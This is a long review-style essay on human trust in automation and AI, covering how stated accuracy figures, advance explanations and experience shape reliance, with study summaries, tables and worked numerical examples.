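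Describing a system's reliability sometimes improves how people use it. *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, a study of underwater mine detection, cites earlier experiments in which operators who knew a system's reliability relied on it more appropriately. Knowing when to expect errors may also help, as Talone (2019) found in *The Effect of Reliability Information and Risk on Appropriate Reliance* with a simulated robot that was 90% reliable in some surroundings and 10% reliable in others.

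### Stated and observed accuracy of AI models

Developers usually test a machine-learning model on data held out from training and publish its accuracy, the share of cases it got right. The model may do better or worse in use, because real cases may differ from the test data. Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, studied how people combine this stated accuracy with what they learn about the model later.

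Participants read descriptions of 40 real speed dates. For each date, they predicted whether one person would want to see the other again, saw a model's prediction, and could then change their own. After the first 20, they saw how accurate they and the model had been. In the first experiment, which had 1,994 participants, some people had read that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on a large data set, and others had received no figure. The model's accuracy on the first 20 dates was always 80%. The stated figures were true. The researchers built four models with these accuracies on 500 test cases, then chose 40 dates for which all four made the same predictions.

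Before the feedback, people followed the model more if they had read a stated figure of 90% or 95% than if they had read 60%, 70% or no figure. After the feedback, the stated figure still had an effect, but a smaller one. The table shows how much of the variation between participants the stated figure accounts for.

| Measure | Before feedback | After feedback |
|---|---|---|
| How often people switched to the model's answer when they disagreed | 6.1% | 1.4% |
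| How often their final answer agreed with the model's | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| Trust that they reported | 4.9% | 0.8% |

These numbers overstate how much the differences between the groups shrank, because variation depends on the squares of differences. If people within each group varied about as much as before, the differences fell to between 40% and 47% of their earlier size. A claim that keeps this much weight after 20 real cases is equivalent to 13 to 18 of the imagined trials described earlier. This estimate is rough, since deciding to follow a model is not the same as estimating its accuracy. But 13 to 18 is very low for a test on 500 cases. It would be about right if a model's accuracy in use typically differed from its published accuracy by 10 percentage points.

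Calling the feedback "experience" is a problem, though, because participants never found out whether any particular prediction was right. Instead, they saw a second stated figure, this one for cases they had just worked on. The experiment therefore shows that people give a lot of weight to a small but relevant sample, though it leaves out the surprise of watching a system fail. Participants also rated their trust for both halves only at the end of the experiment, so their ratings for the first half may reflect what they learned later.

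### Following a model more after a disappointing result

Every group in this experiment agreed with the model more after the feedback, including the people who had read that it was 90% or 95% accurate and then learned that it had been only 80% accurate. If people had simply compared the two figures, these groups should have agreed with it less.

Yin and colleagues think people compared the model with themselves. Only 68 of the 1,994 participants had been at least as accurate as the model. A participant might read that the model is 90% accurate and assume that she is right 80% of the time. She then sees that the model was right 80% of the time and she was right only 60%. Her estimate of the model's accuracy falls by 10 points, but its lead over her grows from 10 points to 20, so it makes sense for her to follow it more.

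The comparison between the model's accuracy and people's own doesn't explain everything. In the second experiment, some people read that the model was 90% accurate and then saw that it had been right only 55% of the time. Those who had been right even less often did not follow it significantly more afterwards. The gap between stated and observed accuracy may have reduced their trust somewhat, but the changes were small and could easily have been due to chance.

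That experiment, with 757 people, also hints at the asymmetry that Barg-Walkow and Rogers found. Participants read that the model's accuracy was either 60% or 90%. When it then turned out to have been right every time, people who had read 60% still followed it less than people who had read 90%. When it turned out to have been right 55% of the time, the stated figure no longer made a detectable difference. The 60% claim was about as hard to reconcile with a perfect record as the 90% claim was with a 55% record. A model that was truly 60% accurate would get 20 out of 20 right about four times in 100,000, and one that was truly 90% accurate would get 11 or fewer right about six times in 100,000.

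It is only a hint, because the two versions used different dates and so aren't directly comparable. The third experiment also weakens it. In that experiment, 1,042 people read that the model's accuracy was either 50% or 90%, then saw it achieve 55%, 80% or 100%. The stated figure affected how often they followed the model at all three levels of observed accuracy. Observed accuracy also had an effect, whichever figure people had read. The effect of a high stated accuracy can therefore persist to some extent after people see poor results, though detecting this may require a large difference between the stated figures.

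### What a percentage means to people

Part of a stated figure's effect may have little to do with its size. In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), people tried to detect deception with the help of a model. They trusted its predictions more when told it was 50% accurate than when told nothing about its accuracy. Perhaps people take a precise number as a sign that somebody has tested the model properly. Explaining the figure as a frequency removed almost all of the increase in trust. By contrast, in Yin and colleagues' first experiment, people who read 60% behaved much like people who received no figure.

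He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, found that familiar analogies could make a system's stated accuracy easier to understand, but that this didn't necessarily improve how people relied on the system or their results with it.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, reused the speed-dating task and added the model's confidence in each prediction. They also asked people after every date how likely the model was to be right, which the 2019 experiments had not done. The model's confidence changed these estimates but had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model or how much trust they reported. Stated and observed accuracy affected all three measures, and after the feedback, observed accuracy had the largest effect on following and reported trust. Rechkemmer and Yin suggest that people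 may rely too much on the small sample of predictions they observe.

*The Role of Expectations and Explicit Accuracy Information* (2026) found a similar split when comparing advice from human experts, algorithms, and systems that combine an algorithm with human judgment. People expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but they didn't use their advice more. When people received explicit accuracy figures, they made more use of the more accurate sources, whatever their type. A specific figure may influence decisions when a vague expectation does not.

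In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, however, people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy were the main predictor of whether they accepted its output. These beliefs varied freely between people and over time, whereas the false figures in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment may have left only a small difference in beliefs by the end. Participants in the belief-updating study also had no second task competing for their attention, which makes it easier to act on doubts.

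### Chatbots that are always wrong

Experience can correct a false expectation only if people can tell when the system is wrong. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, using OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. The researchers gave no accuracy figure, but the instructions in the first experiment warned that the adviser might not always be correct.

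On the first four questions, the AI always argued for the right answer in one group and for the wrong answer in another. On the fifth, it always argued against the participant's answer. The table shows how often participants switched to the AI's answer on the fifth question.

| Experiment | Feedback after each question | AI had always been right | AI had always been wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 61% |
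| 2 | No | 90% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | 48% |

The percentages are lower in the third experiment because its fifth question was one people had answered correctly and felt very sure about, while in the first two experiments it was one they had felt unsure about. The third experiment is the best test of feedback because the researchers randomly assigned its 420 participants to get feedback or not. The AI's record made a large difference to people who got feedback and no significant difference to people who didn't.

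This gives experience a stricter meaning than just using a system. People in the groups without feedback talked to the AI four times but learned almost nothing about whether to follow it. They probably noticed something, since people in the second experiment rated the always-wrong AI as incorrect more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale). But they followed both about equally, so here again their opinion of a system's accuracy had little effect on whether they followed it.

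The AI also had more influence when people conversed with it. In the third experiment, people changed to its answer 42% of the time after a conversation, but only 17% of the time after seeing just a one-line message with the answer. With feedback, though, a good record raised the influence of the one-line messages too, from 6% to 25%, so people can learn whether a source is worth following without building rapport with it.

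Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in these AIs mostly starts high and falls when people see errors, rather than starting low and growing. On the first question of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83% of people who disagreed with it, compared with 50% for human advisers. After four right answers it persuaded 90%, which was not a significant increase. However, the AI was arguing for the truth more often on the first question than on the last, which inflated the first figure. After adjustment for this, the increase was from 74% to 90%, so a good record can probably raise trust as well.

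These experiments don't show what would happen if a chatbot came with a false accuracy figure. Jones and colleagues note that earlier research on persuasion by language models had not varied stated accuracy either. The clearest evidence on a conflict between stated and experienced reliability therefore still comes from simpler systems:

| Study | Stated figure | True or observed figure | Experience | Effect on belief or reported trust | Effect on use |
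|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barg-Walkow and Rogers | 90% | 75% | 2 or 4 days | None detected after day 1 | Little |
| Barg-Walkow and Rogers | 60% | 75% | 2 or 4 days | Too low throughout | Little |
| Yin and colleagues, experiment 1 | 60–95% | 80% | Summary of 20 cases | Smaller, but still present | Smaller, but still present |
| Yin and colleagues, experiment 2 | 60% or 90% | 100% | Summary of 20 cases | Still present | Still present |
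| Yin and colleagues, experiment 2 | 60% or 90% | 55% | Summary of 20 cases | None detected | None detected |
| Yin and colleagues, experiment 3 | 50% or 90% | 55%, 80% or 100% | Summary of 20 cases | Not reported separately | Still present |

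## How does prior information change what people learn from later experience?

What people hear about a system beforehand can affect how they interpret a failure, how closely they check the system, and whether they use it enough to learn anything. The view that experience corrects a false reliability figure, quickly or slowly, assumes that people with different starting points learn from the same evidence, but often they don't. For example, when glare from a white lorry stopped the commuter's car on the hard shoulder that Thursday, a driver who had read about glare might have thought a safety feature was working correctly. A driver who expected no trouble might have been reading her messages and had no idea what caused the stop. A driver who distrusted the system would have had it switched off and learned nothing about it.

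### The perfect automation schema

People who expect machines to work almost without error, an expectation called the perfect automation schema, should trust a new system a lot at first, then lose that trust after an error they would forgive in a colleague.

In three studies reported in *The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003), students at Cameron University looked at slides of the terrain at Fort Sill, a US Army post, and decided whether each one showed a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid also indicated whether a soldier was present. The students initially considered the aid trustworthy and reliable, but after seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids. Explaining why the aid might err prevented this distrust and increased both trust in the aid and reliance on it, even when that trust was unwarranted.

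An explanation should increase trust only if it helps people tell when the system is likely to work and when it is likely to fail. Suppose the commuter makes 20 trips, and the system fails on the two with strong glare and on no others. Without an explanation, she knows only that it works 90% of the time. If she knows that glare causes the failures, she can see that the system worked on all 18 of the other trips, so she has reason to trust it more on a cloudy day and less when the sun is low. But if she can't tell in advance which trips will have glare, the explanation doesn't help her, and her trust should still match the 90% success rate. If her trust rises anyway, the explanation has only made the errors seem excusable. The unwarranted trust in the soldier task suggests that this happened to some of the students.

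The perfect automation schema combines two ideas, high expectations and harsh reactions to errors, which don't have to go together. Huber, Lee and colleagues (2015), in *Measuring Individual Differences in the Perfect Automation Schema*, measured each with a separate questionnaire scale, then had people work with imperfect aids in two studies. The scales were only weakly related. People who scored high on "all-or-none thinking", the view that automation either works or doesn't, lost more trust after errors. High expectations were not significantly related to the loss of trust. This is hard to reconcile with the view that errors reduce trust because they are surprising, since errors should surprise people with high expectations the most.

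Two people with the same expectation could react differently to the same error. Suppose both expect a new aid to be right about 97% of the time. The first thinks there is a 95% chance that the aid works properly and is right 99% of the time, and a 5% chance that it is defective and right only half the time. The second gives her 97% estimate the weight of 20 imagined trials. If the aid then makes an error, the first person suspects a defect, because a defective aid is 50 times as likely to make an error as a working one, and now expects it to be right only 63% of the time. The second person's estimate falls to 92%. After five correct answers, the first person's estimate is back up to 95% and the second's is 94%. All-or-none thinking may not work this way in practice, but if it does, it would help explain why trust can fall sharply after a single fault and recover soon afterwards.

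Other evidence doesn't fit the schema. In *The (Im)perfect Automation Schema*, Rieger, Kugler and colleagues (2023) used the X-ray task where the adviser was an AI, a human expert or a human novice, and gave people support that was perfect at first, then imperfect, then perfect again. Trust fell and recovered in the same way for all three advisers. People also trusted the human expert more than the AI at first, the reverse of what the schema predicts. Madhavan's luggage screeners, however, had reacted more strongly to errors by an "expert" machine than by an "expert" human, so the effect of such labels on how people react to errors is inconsistent.

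*Engaging with AI* (2025) reports that people who trusted a decision aid most at the start tended to trust it less after using it, while those with medium initial trust tended to trust it more. The paper suggests that the aid didn't meet the first group's high expectations. But regression to the mean would produce much the same pattern. Some people give an unusually high first rating because of a passing mood or a careless click, and their second rating will probably be lower whatever the aid does. Ruling this out would require a comparison group that rated the aid twice without using it in between.

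### Warning drivers about a malfunction

Kraus and colleagues tested whether an advance explanation protects trust when something goes wrong. Their 2019 paper reports the driving-simulator experiment with 31 people (Study 1) and a second with 47 (Study 2). In both, drivers played a game on a tablet while the car drove itself, and the researchers paused the simulation after each overtaking manoeuvre to have them rate their trust on the same 7-point scale. About halfway through the drive, some of the cars malfunctioned and went into a "safe mode".

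In Study 1, trust among the 16 people whose car malfunctioned fell from 5.69 to 5.06, then recovered to 5.74 one manoeuvre later. In Study 2, about half of the participants learned before driving that reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could confuse the sensors and trigger the safe mode. The others learned only that the car had a safe mode for malfunctions.

| Group in Study 2 | People | Trust before | Trust just after | One manoeuvre later |
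|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malfunction, no explanation | 11 | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Malfunction, explanation | 12 | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |
| No malfunction, no explanation | 13 | 5.98 | 6.09 | 6.11 |
| No malfunction, explanation | 11 | 5.73 | 5.61 | 5.93 |

The dip in trust after the malfunction was statistically significant in the group without an explanation but not in the group with one. Kraus and colleagues concluded that the explanation had prevented the loss of trust. But a significant dip in one small group and a non-significant dip in another don't show that the two dips differ. The published figures allow a rough direct comparison. Measured as the distance between trust just after the malfunction and the average of the ratings on either side, the dip was 0.45 points without the explanation and 0.12 with it. If the explanation had no effect, a difference this large would still occur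 by chance about one time in seven.

Comparison with the groups that had no malfunction makes the evidence somewhat stronger. At the same point in the drive, trust also dipped by 0.22 points among informed drivers whose car worked perfectly. Kraus and colleagues suggest that the longer-than-usual questionnaire at that point may have made people more critical. Relative to drivers whose car worked, the malfunction lowered trust by about half a point among uninformed drivers and not at all among informed drivers. By the same rough method, chance alone would produce this pattern only about 4% of the time. But the result depends heavily on the unpredicted dip among the 11 informed drivers whose car worked, so a larger study is needed to confirm it.

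Unlike the uninformed drivers, the informed drivers had also experienced a malfunction and the safe mode during practice, which may be why they stayed calm. Study 1 makes this less likely, because everyone in it practised a malfunction without learning the reason for it, and trust still fell by 0.63 points when the malfunction happened again. Practice alone therefore doesn't seem to be enough, although practice with an explanation may work better than an explanation alone.

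A company might worry that such a warning will put people off. Before the main drive, trust averaged 5.19 among the informed drivers and 5.33 among the others. The difference was not significant, but the sample was so small that the results are compatible with anything from a loss of about 0.7 points to a gain of about 0.4. The warning could therefore have reduced trust more than the malfunction did.

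### Descriptions that leave problems out

A longer experiment tested what happens when the advance information is wrong. Beggiato and Krems (2013), in *The evolution of mental model, trust and acceptance of adaptive cruise control*, studied a cruise control that couldn't handle every situation on the road. Beggiato's thesis, *Changes in motivational and higher level cognitive processes*, describes the method. Three matched groups of 17 people drove the same 56 km of simulated motorway three times within six weeks, with the same system. The first group read a correct description of it. The second read an idealised one that omitted the problems they would meet. The third read one that included problems that never occurred.

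Trust grew steadily in the group that had read the correct description. It also grew in the group that had read about imaginary problems, though from a lower starting level. In the group that had read the idealised description, trust began slightly higher but fell throughout the experiment. All three groups met the same limitations on the road, so their different reactions must have come from what they had read, though chance may have contributed because each group had only 17 people.

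With experience, all three groups of drivers came to describe the system much as the correctly informed group did. By the later drives, those who had read the idealised description knew about the problems, which should no longer have surprised them, yet their trust kept falling. The thesis suggests that trust suffers when people have to put a lot of effort into correcting their idea of a system. These drivers may also have reasonably concluded that if the description left out one problem, it might have left out others. That would give them reason to stay wary even after they had learned to handle the problems they knew about.

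This may be why the decline lasted, whereas trust in the Ulm simulator recovered within minutes. The uninformed drivers in Ulm at least knew that malfunctions were possible and that the car had a safe mode for them. They also saw only one malfunction, while the cruise-control drivers repeatedly ran into limitations.

The imaginary problems had less lasting influence than the understated reliability figure in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment, perhaps partly because they were specific. A driver who has read that the system will lose track of the car ahead in a certain kind of bend can check this each time she drives through one, and a few uneventful bends give her good evidence against it. A claim that an aid is right 60% of the time is harder to test this way, because no single success is strong evidence against it.

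Correct information also saves time. In the simulator experiment reported in *The Impact of a Priori Information on Drivers' Mental Models* (2024), 45 people drove an automated car for half an hour. One group knew all the conditions for switching the system on and all the limitations they would meet, while the other knew only a third of each. After the drive, the second group understood the system about as well as the first group had before driving, but they had to learn while already relying on the car.

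### How closely people check

Prior information can also affect whether people notice that a system has failed. Beggiato and Krems measured this by giving drivers a secondary visual task and recording how often they completed it in different situations, since drivers who expect trouble should put the task aside and watch the road.

Correctly informed drivers did less of the side task in situations the cruise control might not handle. Drivers given the idealised description cut back only after they had experienced the problem once, which might be too late on a real road. Drivers who had read about imaginary problems relaxed as early as the second drive, when the problems had not appeared. The thesis describes this as a loss of awareness. That is a fair concern for a problem that is real but rare, because a driver who has read that the system can fail in heavy snow may have stopped thinking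 about it by the time it snows.

People who check an aid less also learn less about it, because they count the errors they miss as successes. Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time and its errors go unnoticed unless the user checks. A trusting user who checks only one answer in five will notice errors in about 4% of all answers, so the aid will seem to be right 96% of the time. This would appear to confirm an initial expectation of 95%. If she counted only the answers she had checked, she would learn more slowly, but her estimate would move towards 80%.

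The evidence is mixed on whether trust itself controls how much people check automation. Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that operators of a simulated pasteurisation plant monitored its automation more when they trusted it less. But participants in Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment quickly corrected for the overstated figure, which suggests otherwise.

What people know about a system may matter more here than how much they trust it. *Reaction to a critical situation during driving with Adaptive Cruise Control* (Bianchi Piccinini, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2015) compared regular users of cruise control with non-users when the system failed. Drivers' reactions depended on their understanding of the system but not on their trust in it. With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect of trust. Still, the finding makes sense, because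 a driver can trust her cruise control completely on an open motorway and also know which bends it may not handle.

However, knowing more about a system doesn't always help people react better. In the 2024 experiment with 45 drivers, complete information helped people rely on the system appropriately, but they did not take over faster or more skilfully when they had to. Once a car requests a takeover, every driver knows that something is wrong, so prior information may no longer give much of an advantage.

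### Whether people use the system enough to learn

As Lee and See write, people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't. This can create a loop in which initial trust affects how much people use a system, their use determines how much evidence they get about it, and that evidence changes their trust.

Suppose that an aid is right 80% of the time and that two people misjudge it by the same amount, one expecting 95% and the other 65%. Each weights that expectation as if it came from 10 trials. Each has 10 cases a day that the aid could help with. The trusting person uses it for nine and the distrustful person for one, and they learn whether it was right only when they use it. The table shows their average estimates of its accuracy.

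| Working days | Trusting: cases seen | Trusting: estimate | Distrustful: cases seen | Distrustful: estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 95% | 0 | 65% |
| 1 | 9 | 88% | 1 | 66% |
| 5 | 45 | 83% | 5 | 70% |
| 20 | 180 | 81% | 20 | 75% |
| 40 | 360 | 80% | 40 | 77% |

The trusting person's estimate gets within three points of the truth in a week, while the distrustful person's takes eight weeks, although she learns just as much from each case. In reality she would probably use the aid more as her estimate rose, and so learn faster. But she might also never start using it. If she is right 70% of the time by herself and uses the aid only when she thinks it is better than she is, an estimate of 65% would keep her from ever trying it and learning how accurate it is.

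People can get stuck like this even if their expectations were accurate. Suppose people who are right 75% of the time without help correctly expect the aid to be right 80% of the time, but weigh that expectation as if it came from only five trials. A fifth of them will see the aid fail on the first case, lower their estimate to 67%, and stop using it. Another 16% will see a success and then a failure, lower their estimate to 71%, and also stop. Over a third of the group will therefore abandon an aid that is better than they are within two cases. Nobody gets stuck with too much trust in this way, because people who overrate the aid keep using it and seeing its errors. Someone who thinks ahead would try the aid a few more times than her estimate justifies, because each try also gives her information.

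Researchers have evidence for parts of this loop. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, people's beliefs about the AI's accuracy predicted whether they accepted its output, and they carried those beliefs from one task to the next. If they rated the AI 10 points lower at the end of one task, they rated it 3 to 4 points lower at the start of the next, even though its accuracy differed between tasks. Someone whose opinion of an AI falls by 30 points after it corrects her grammar might therefore start about 10 points lower when she considers letting it plan a trip, and outside an experiment that could be enough to stop her from trying.

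The loop between trust and reliance probably depends more on what people think of a particular system than on their general attitude to machines. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier research in which people's propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI advice. It hypothesises that the trust a person reports after one problem does predict whether they accept the AI's advice on the next, and that people with low trust reject more of its correct advice.

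Other results suggest that the loop is often weak. In Barg-Walkow and Rogers's experiment, for example, the stated figures hardly affected use. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) describes three ways feedback can fail to correct how people use an AI: their stated belief doesn't change, it changes too little, or it changes but their reliance stays the same. If reliance doesn't change with belief, distrustful people will keep using the system, perhaps from habit or because their job requires it, and will see the same evidence as everyone else.

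Most experiments are also poorly suited to detecting this loop. In the picture-recognition task, for example, participants saw every recommendation and then the right answer, so those who rejected all the aid's advice got as much information about it as those who accepted it all. A better test would show people the system's results only when they chose to use it, but would require some of the distrustful participants to use it for the first week. If lack of use keeps their trust low, those required to use the system should come to trust it as much as the initially trusting users do, while the other distrustful participants should continue to trust it less.

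People who trust a system more see more cases because they use it more, but they may check each one less carefully. Which effect matters more probably depends on how obvious the errors are. A driver will almost certainly notice if her car stops on the hard shoulder, so using the system should correct too much trust in it. Too little trust may last, because she leaves the system off. A chatbot's wrong answer can look just like a right one, and in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, an AI with a bad record lost hardly any influence unless people got feedback. Too much trust in a system like that can last however often people use it.

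## Are initial and dynamic learned trust one process or two?

Prior information can affect people's trust long after they start using a system, but that doesn't establish whether trust before use and trust during use are separate psychological processes. A person may have one belief about the system and revise it whenever she learns something. On this view, initial learned trust is the belief at first use (the starting value in the delta rule), and dynamic learned trust is the same belief at any later time. *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation* (Hopko and Mehta, 2021) describes learned trust similarly, as a mental model that people build from both a system's reputation and their own use of it.

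The alternative is that people form trust before use through one process, perhaps a quick feeling about the machine, and adjust it during use through another, perhaps keeping track of results. If there is only one belief, a company that knows what its customers expect, and how firmly, can predict how they will react to the product's first error. If there are two processes, customers with identical expectations may react differently depending on whether those expectations came from advertising or a trial.

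### What would count as two processes?

Researchers often separate types of trust by their causes. Cui and colleagues, for example, use a framework where initial trust comes from a person's general tendency to trust and from indirect experience, such as other people's reports, while "ongoing" trust also reflects what the system does during use. "Post-task" trust forms after the interaction. These types have different causes by definition. We would therefore learn little about how people's minds work from finding that reputation matters before use and performance matters during use, since nobody can base trust on performance they haven't seen.

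A single belief can have different correlates at different times. Suppose that many people use an aid that is right 75% of the time. Before use, their estimates of its reliability have a standard deviation of 15 points and correlate at 0.60 with some personality trait. Each person then sees a different set of 20 cases and updates their estimate by the delta rule with a learning rate of 0.05. Afterward, the estimates correlate at only 0.38 with the trait. They now correlate at 0.74 with the number of cases the aid happened to get right for each person, which was uncorrelated with the initial estimates. A researcher who saw only these correlations might think that the two sets of estimates measured different attitudes.

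The speed at which trust changes is a similar case. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes people's assessment of a new technology as vague and unstable before it stabilises. Someone who counts trials would show the same pattern.

So evidence for two processes has to be something that one belief could not easily produce.

| Possible difference | How one belief could produce it | What one belief could not easily produce |
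|---|---|---|
| Causes | People know different things before and during use | The same information affects trust at one time and not at the other |
| Link to behaviour | People act more readily on a belief they are sure of | People with the same belief, held equally firmly, act differently because some read about the system and others watched it |
| Rule of change | Each new case counts for less as experience grows | Bad news counts for more than good news during use, but not before it |
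| Learning rate | People learn slowly when they hold a prior firmly | A prior slows learning by more than its firmness warrants |

### The same questions before and after use

Merritt and Ilgen (2008) make a well-known argument for a distinction in *Not All Trust Is Created Equal*. They had 255 students search X-ray images of luggage for weapons with an automated aid, and asked them the same six questions about trust before and after they used it. The answers related differently to other variables at the two times. Merritt and Ilgen concluded that the questions had measured two types of trust, which they call dispositional and history-based. *Trusting Robocop* summarises earlier research that similarly found that dispositional trust and extraversion were related to trust in automation mainly early on, before people had much basis for judging the machine.

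The questions were identical, so differences in wording can't explain the result. But the correlations would also change if people had only one belief, as the example of the 75% reliable aid illustrates.

"Dispositional" trust in this experiment also isn't the same as initial learned trust. A student knows hardly anything about a new laboratory aid, so her first answers presumably reflect her attitude to machines in general. The experiment therefore mostly compares a general attitude with an opinion of one machine, and few people would expect those to be the same. The commuter's trust before use, by contrast, already drew on some evidence about her own car.

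### A robot drives towards people

Miller and colleagues measured general propensity to trust, initial learned trust and dynamic learned trust in the same people. The 28 participants in the analysis helped unbox a humanoid household robot, watched a short demonstration, and then rated their anxiety and their trust in the robot. An operator then remotely drove the robot towards each participant twice, starting 3.70 metres away, until the participant told it to stop. After each approach, participants answered the same seven trust questions on a scale from 1 to 7. Average trust rose from 5.10 before the approaches to 5.34 after the first and 5.54 after the second.

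The table shows how ratings from before the first approach correlated with trust at each point.

| Rating before the first approach | Trust before | Trust after first approach | Trust after second approach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot | – | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| Propensity to trust automation | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Anxiety | −0.59 | −0.36 | −0.31 |
| Negative attitude to robots | −0.47 | −0.58 | −0.57 |
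| Robot seems competent | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0.18 |
| Robot seems uncanny | −0.63 | −0.62 | −0.62 |

Miller and colleagues see these results as support for separate layers of trust that build on one another. In their analysis, propensity, or people's general tendency to trust machines, affected trust after the first approach through initial trust in this robot and had no detectable effect beyond that.

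That is also what one would expect if each person had a single belief, because a trusting disposition would raise the starting point and the difference would carry over into later ratings. The fading influence of anxiety is also consistent with a single belief. If anxiety affected only the starting point, its correlation with trust should be about −0.59 × 0.79, or −0.47, after the first approach and about −0.42 after the second. The actual correlations are somewhat weaker, but with 28 people the differences could easily be due to chance.

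Two-process theorists can explain the same numbers by saying that a first process produces initial trust, which is then the input to a second. The strong correlations between the trust ratings don't settle the question either, because two linked processes may produce similar ratings. The correlations are also imprecise, since a correlation of 0.79 in a sample this small is compatible with a true value from about 0.59 to 0.90.

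The results for negative attitudes to robots are harder to explain by initial trust alone. By the same multiplication, the correlation between these attitudes and trust should have weakened to about −0.37 and −0.34, but it strengthened to −0.58 and −0.57. People who disliked robots ended up trusting this one less than their first ratings would predict. Perhaps they found the approaching robot more threatening than others did, in which case their prior attitude affected what they learned from the encounter. However, a discrepancy this large would arise by chance about one time in 20, and it could have appeared in any of several rows.

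The results have other possible explanations. Participants rated their anxiety only once, so its correlation with trust may have weakened because nervous people calmed down. They answered the same questions three times in under an hour and may have remembered their earlier answers, which would make trust look more stable than it was. They also gave the "initial" rating after the demonstration, so it already partly reflected performance they had observed.

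Most importantly, the robot never failed. A single belief and two separate processes would both produce stable trust when nothing surprising happens, and the difference might show only in how people react to an error. The experiment also provides little evidence about behaviour. People let the robot come closer the second time, to 19 centimetres instead of 35, but neither initial nor dynamic trust correlated significantly with the distance they chose.

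### From feeling or faith to performance

A more specific two-process theory holds that people first trust a machine because of how they feel about it, and later because of how it performs. Miller and colleagues offer two explanations for such a shift. One is that people get new information once they can see what the robot does. The other is that people start to think more analytically, because the risks of using the robot give them a reason to examine the evidence. Before use, they may have little reason to do this and so go by their feelings.

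The process changes only if the way people think changes, and that need not happen at first use. Someone choosing a car for her family may study test reports for weeks, then, after a year of driving it, distrust it one evening because she is in a bad mood. In the online experiment on brand reputation and test reports, people who enjoy thinking problems through relied more on the reports. Nobody had used the system yet, so at least some of them were already thinking analytically before first use.

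The ratings of the robot don't show a clear move away from feelings either. How uncanny the robot seemed beforehand was as strongly related to trust after it had approached people twice as before, while how competent it seemed became less strongly related to it. This is the reverse of what the theory suggests, but it makes sense because people had plenty of opportunity to find the robot uncanny as it drove towards them, without seeing whether it could do housework.

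In 1994, Muir proposed an older version of the theory, adapted from a model of trust in lasting human relationships. *A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Jieun Lee, 2020) describes its three stages. Trust is first based on predictability, meaning that the machine behaves consistently. It is later based on dependability, which concerns the machine as a whole rather than particular actions. Finally, it is based on faith that the machine will cope with situations the user hasn't yet seen.

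Muir and Moray tested this in 1996 with a simulated pasteurisation plant and found the opposite order. Faith best predicted overall trust at first, then dependability, and finally predictability. Many researchers have cited this result, and it is intuitive, because a new user has no experience of the machine's performance and must rely on faith.

Lee rebuilt the plant in new software and repeated the experiment with 12 male students in Japan. After each run, they rated their overall trust in the pump, its predictability, its dependability and their faith in it. The analysis covered nine students because the other three let the main vat run empty and crashed the plant. The table shows how much of the variation in overall trust each of the other ratings explained by itself.

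| Stage | Predictability | Dependability | Faith |
|---|---|---|---|
| First use of the automatic pump | 42% | 90% | 45% |
| First training session | 83% | 92% | 69% |
| Last training session | 42% | 86% | 26% |
| Experimental session with an accurate pump and display | 69% | 90% | 52% |

Dependability ranked first throughout, and faith rose and fell with no clear trend. But with only nine people, one unusual student could change the ranking. The three ratings were also closely related, so it is hard to tell which of them mattered. A separate analysis in the same thesis gives a figure of 80% for dependability after the first training session, which would make it about level with predictability.

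The wording of the questions is a bigger problem. Lee measured dependability by asking how far the students could count on the pump to do its job, and overall trust by asking how far they trusted the pump. These are nearly the same question, so dependability would be likely to predict trust best at every stage, whatever psychological process produced that trust. The faith question, about whether the pump would cope with other conditions in future, requires a harder judgement, so people may answer it less consistently.

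Lee also reports a driving-simulator experiment and another version of the plant task with engineering students. Dependability was again the best predictor of initial trust and usually of later trust. But among the engineering students, faith became the best predictor when they felt they understood how all the plant's subsystems worked. This suggests that the basis of trust depends partly on what people know, not just on how long they have used the machine. Faith also seems less blind in this case, since someone who understands a pump can reasonably predict how it will behave in new conditions.

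*Does automation trust evolve from a leap of faith?* (Long, Lee and colleagues, 2022) reports two experiments with the plant, one with engineering students. Dependability predicted trust best at first, and predictability and faith became important later. The results matched neither Muir's order nor its reverse. These replications come from overlapping teams and use the same task, so they aren't fully independent, but they leave little support for the claim that trust in machines begins with faith.

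Even a reliable sequence of stages would not have shown that there are two processes. Before a person has seen the pump work, she can only guess whether it is predictable. After 50 runs she can judge its predictability better, and her overall opinion would naturally depend more on that judgment.

### When reputation weakens learning

Research on trust between people suggests that a reputation can keep affecting trust after people start interacting. In a trust game, a player can keep some money or risk it on a partner, who may share the proceeds or keep them all. In *Perceptions of moral character modulate the neural systems of reward*, Delgado, Frank and Phelps (2005) had people play this game with hypothetical partners after reading vivid accounts of the partners' lives. One partner seemed morally good, one neutral and one suspect. All three shared equally often, yet players continued to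 take more risks with the good partner.

Delgado and colleagues also measured activity in the caudate nucleus, a structure deep in the brain that helps people learn from rewards. Its response differed between good and bad outcomes with the neutral partner, differed only weakly with the suspect partner, and did not differ with the good partner. They suggest that moral impressions can make people rely less on feedback.

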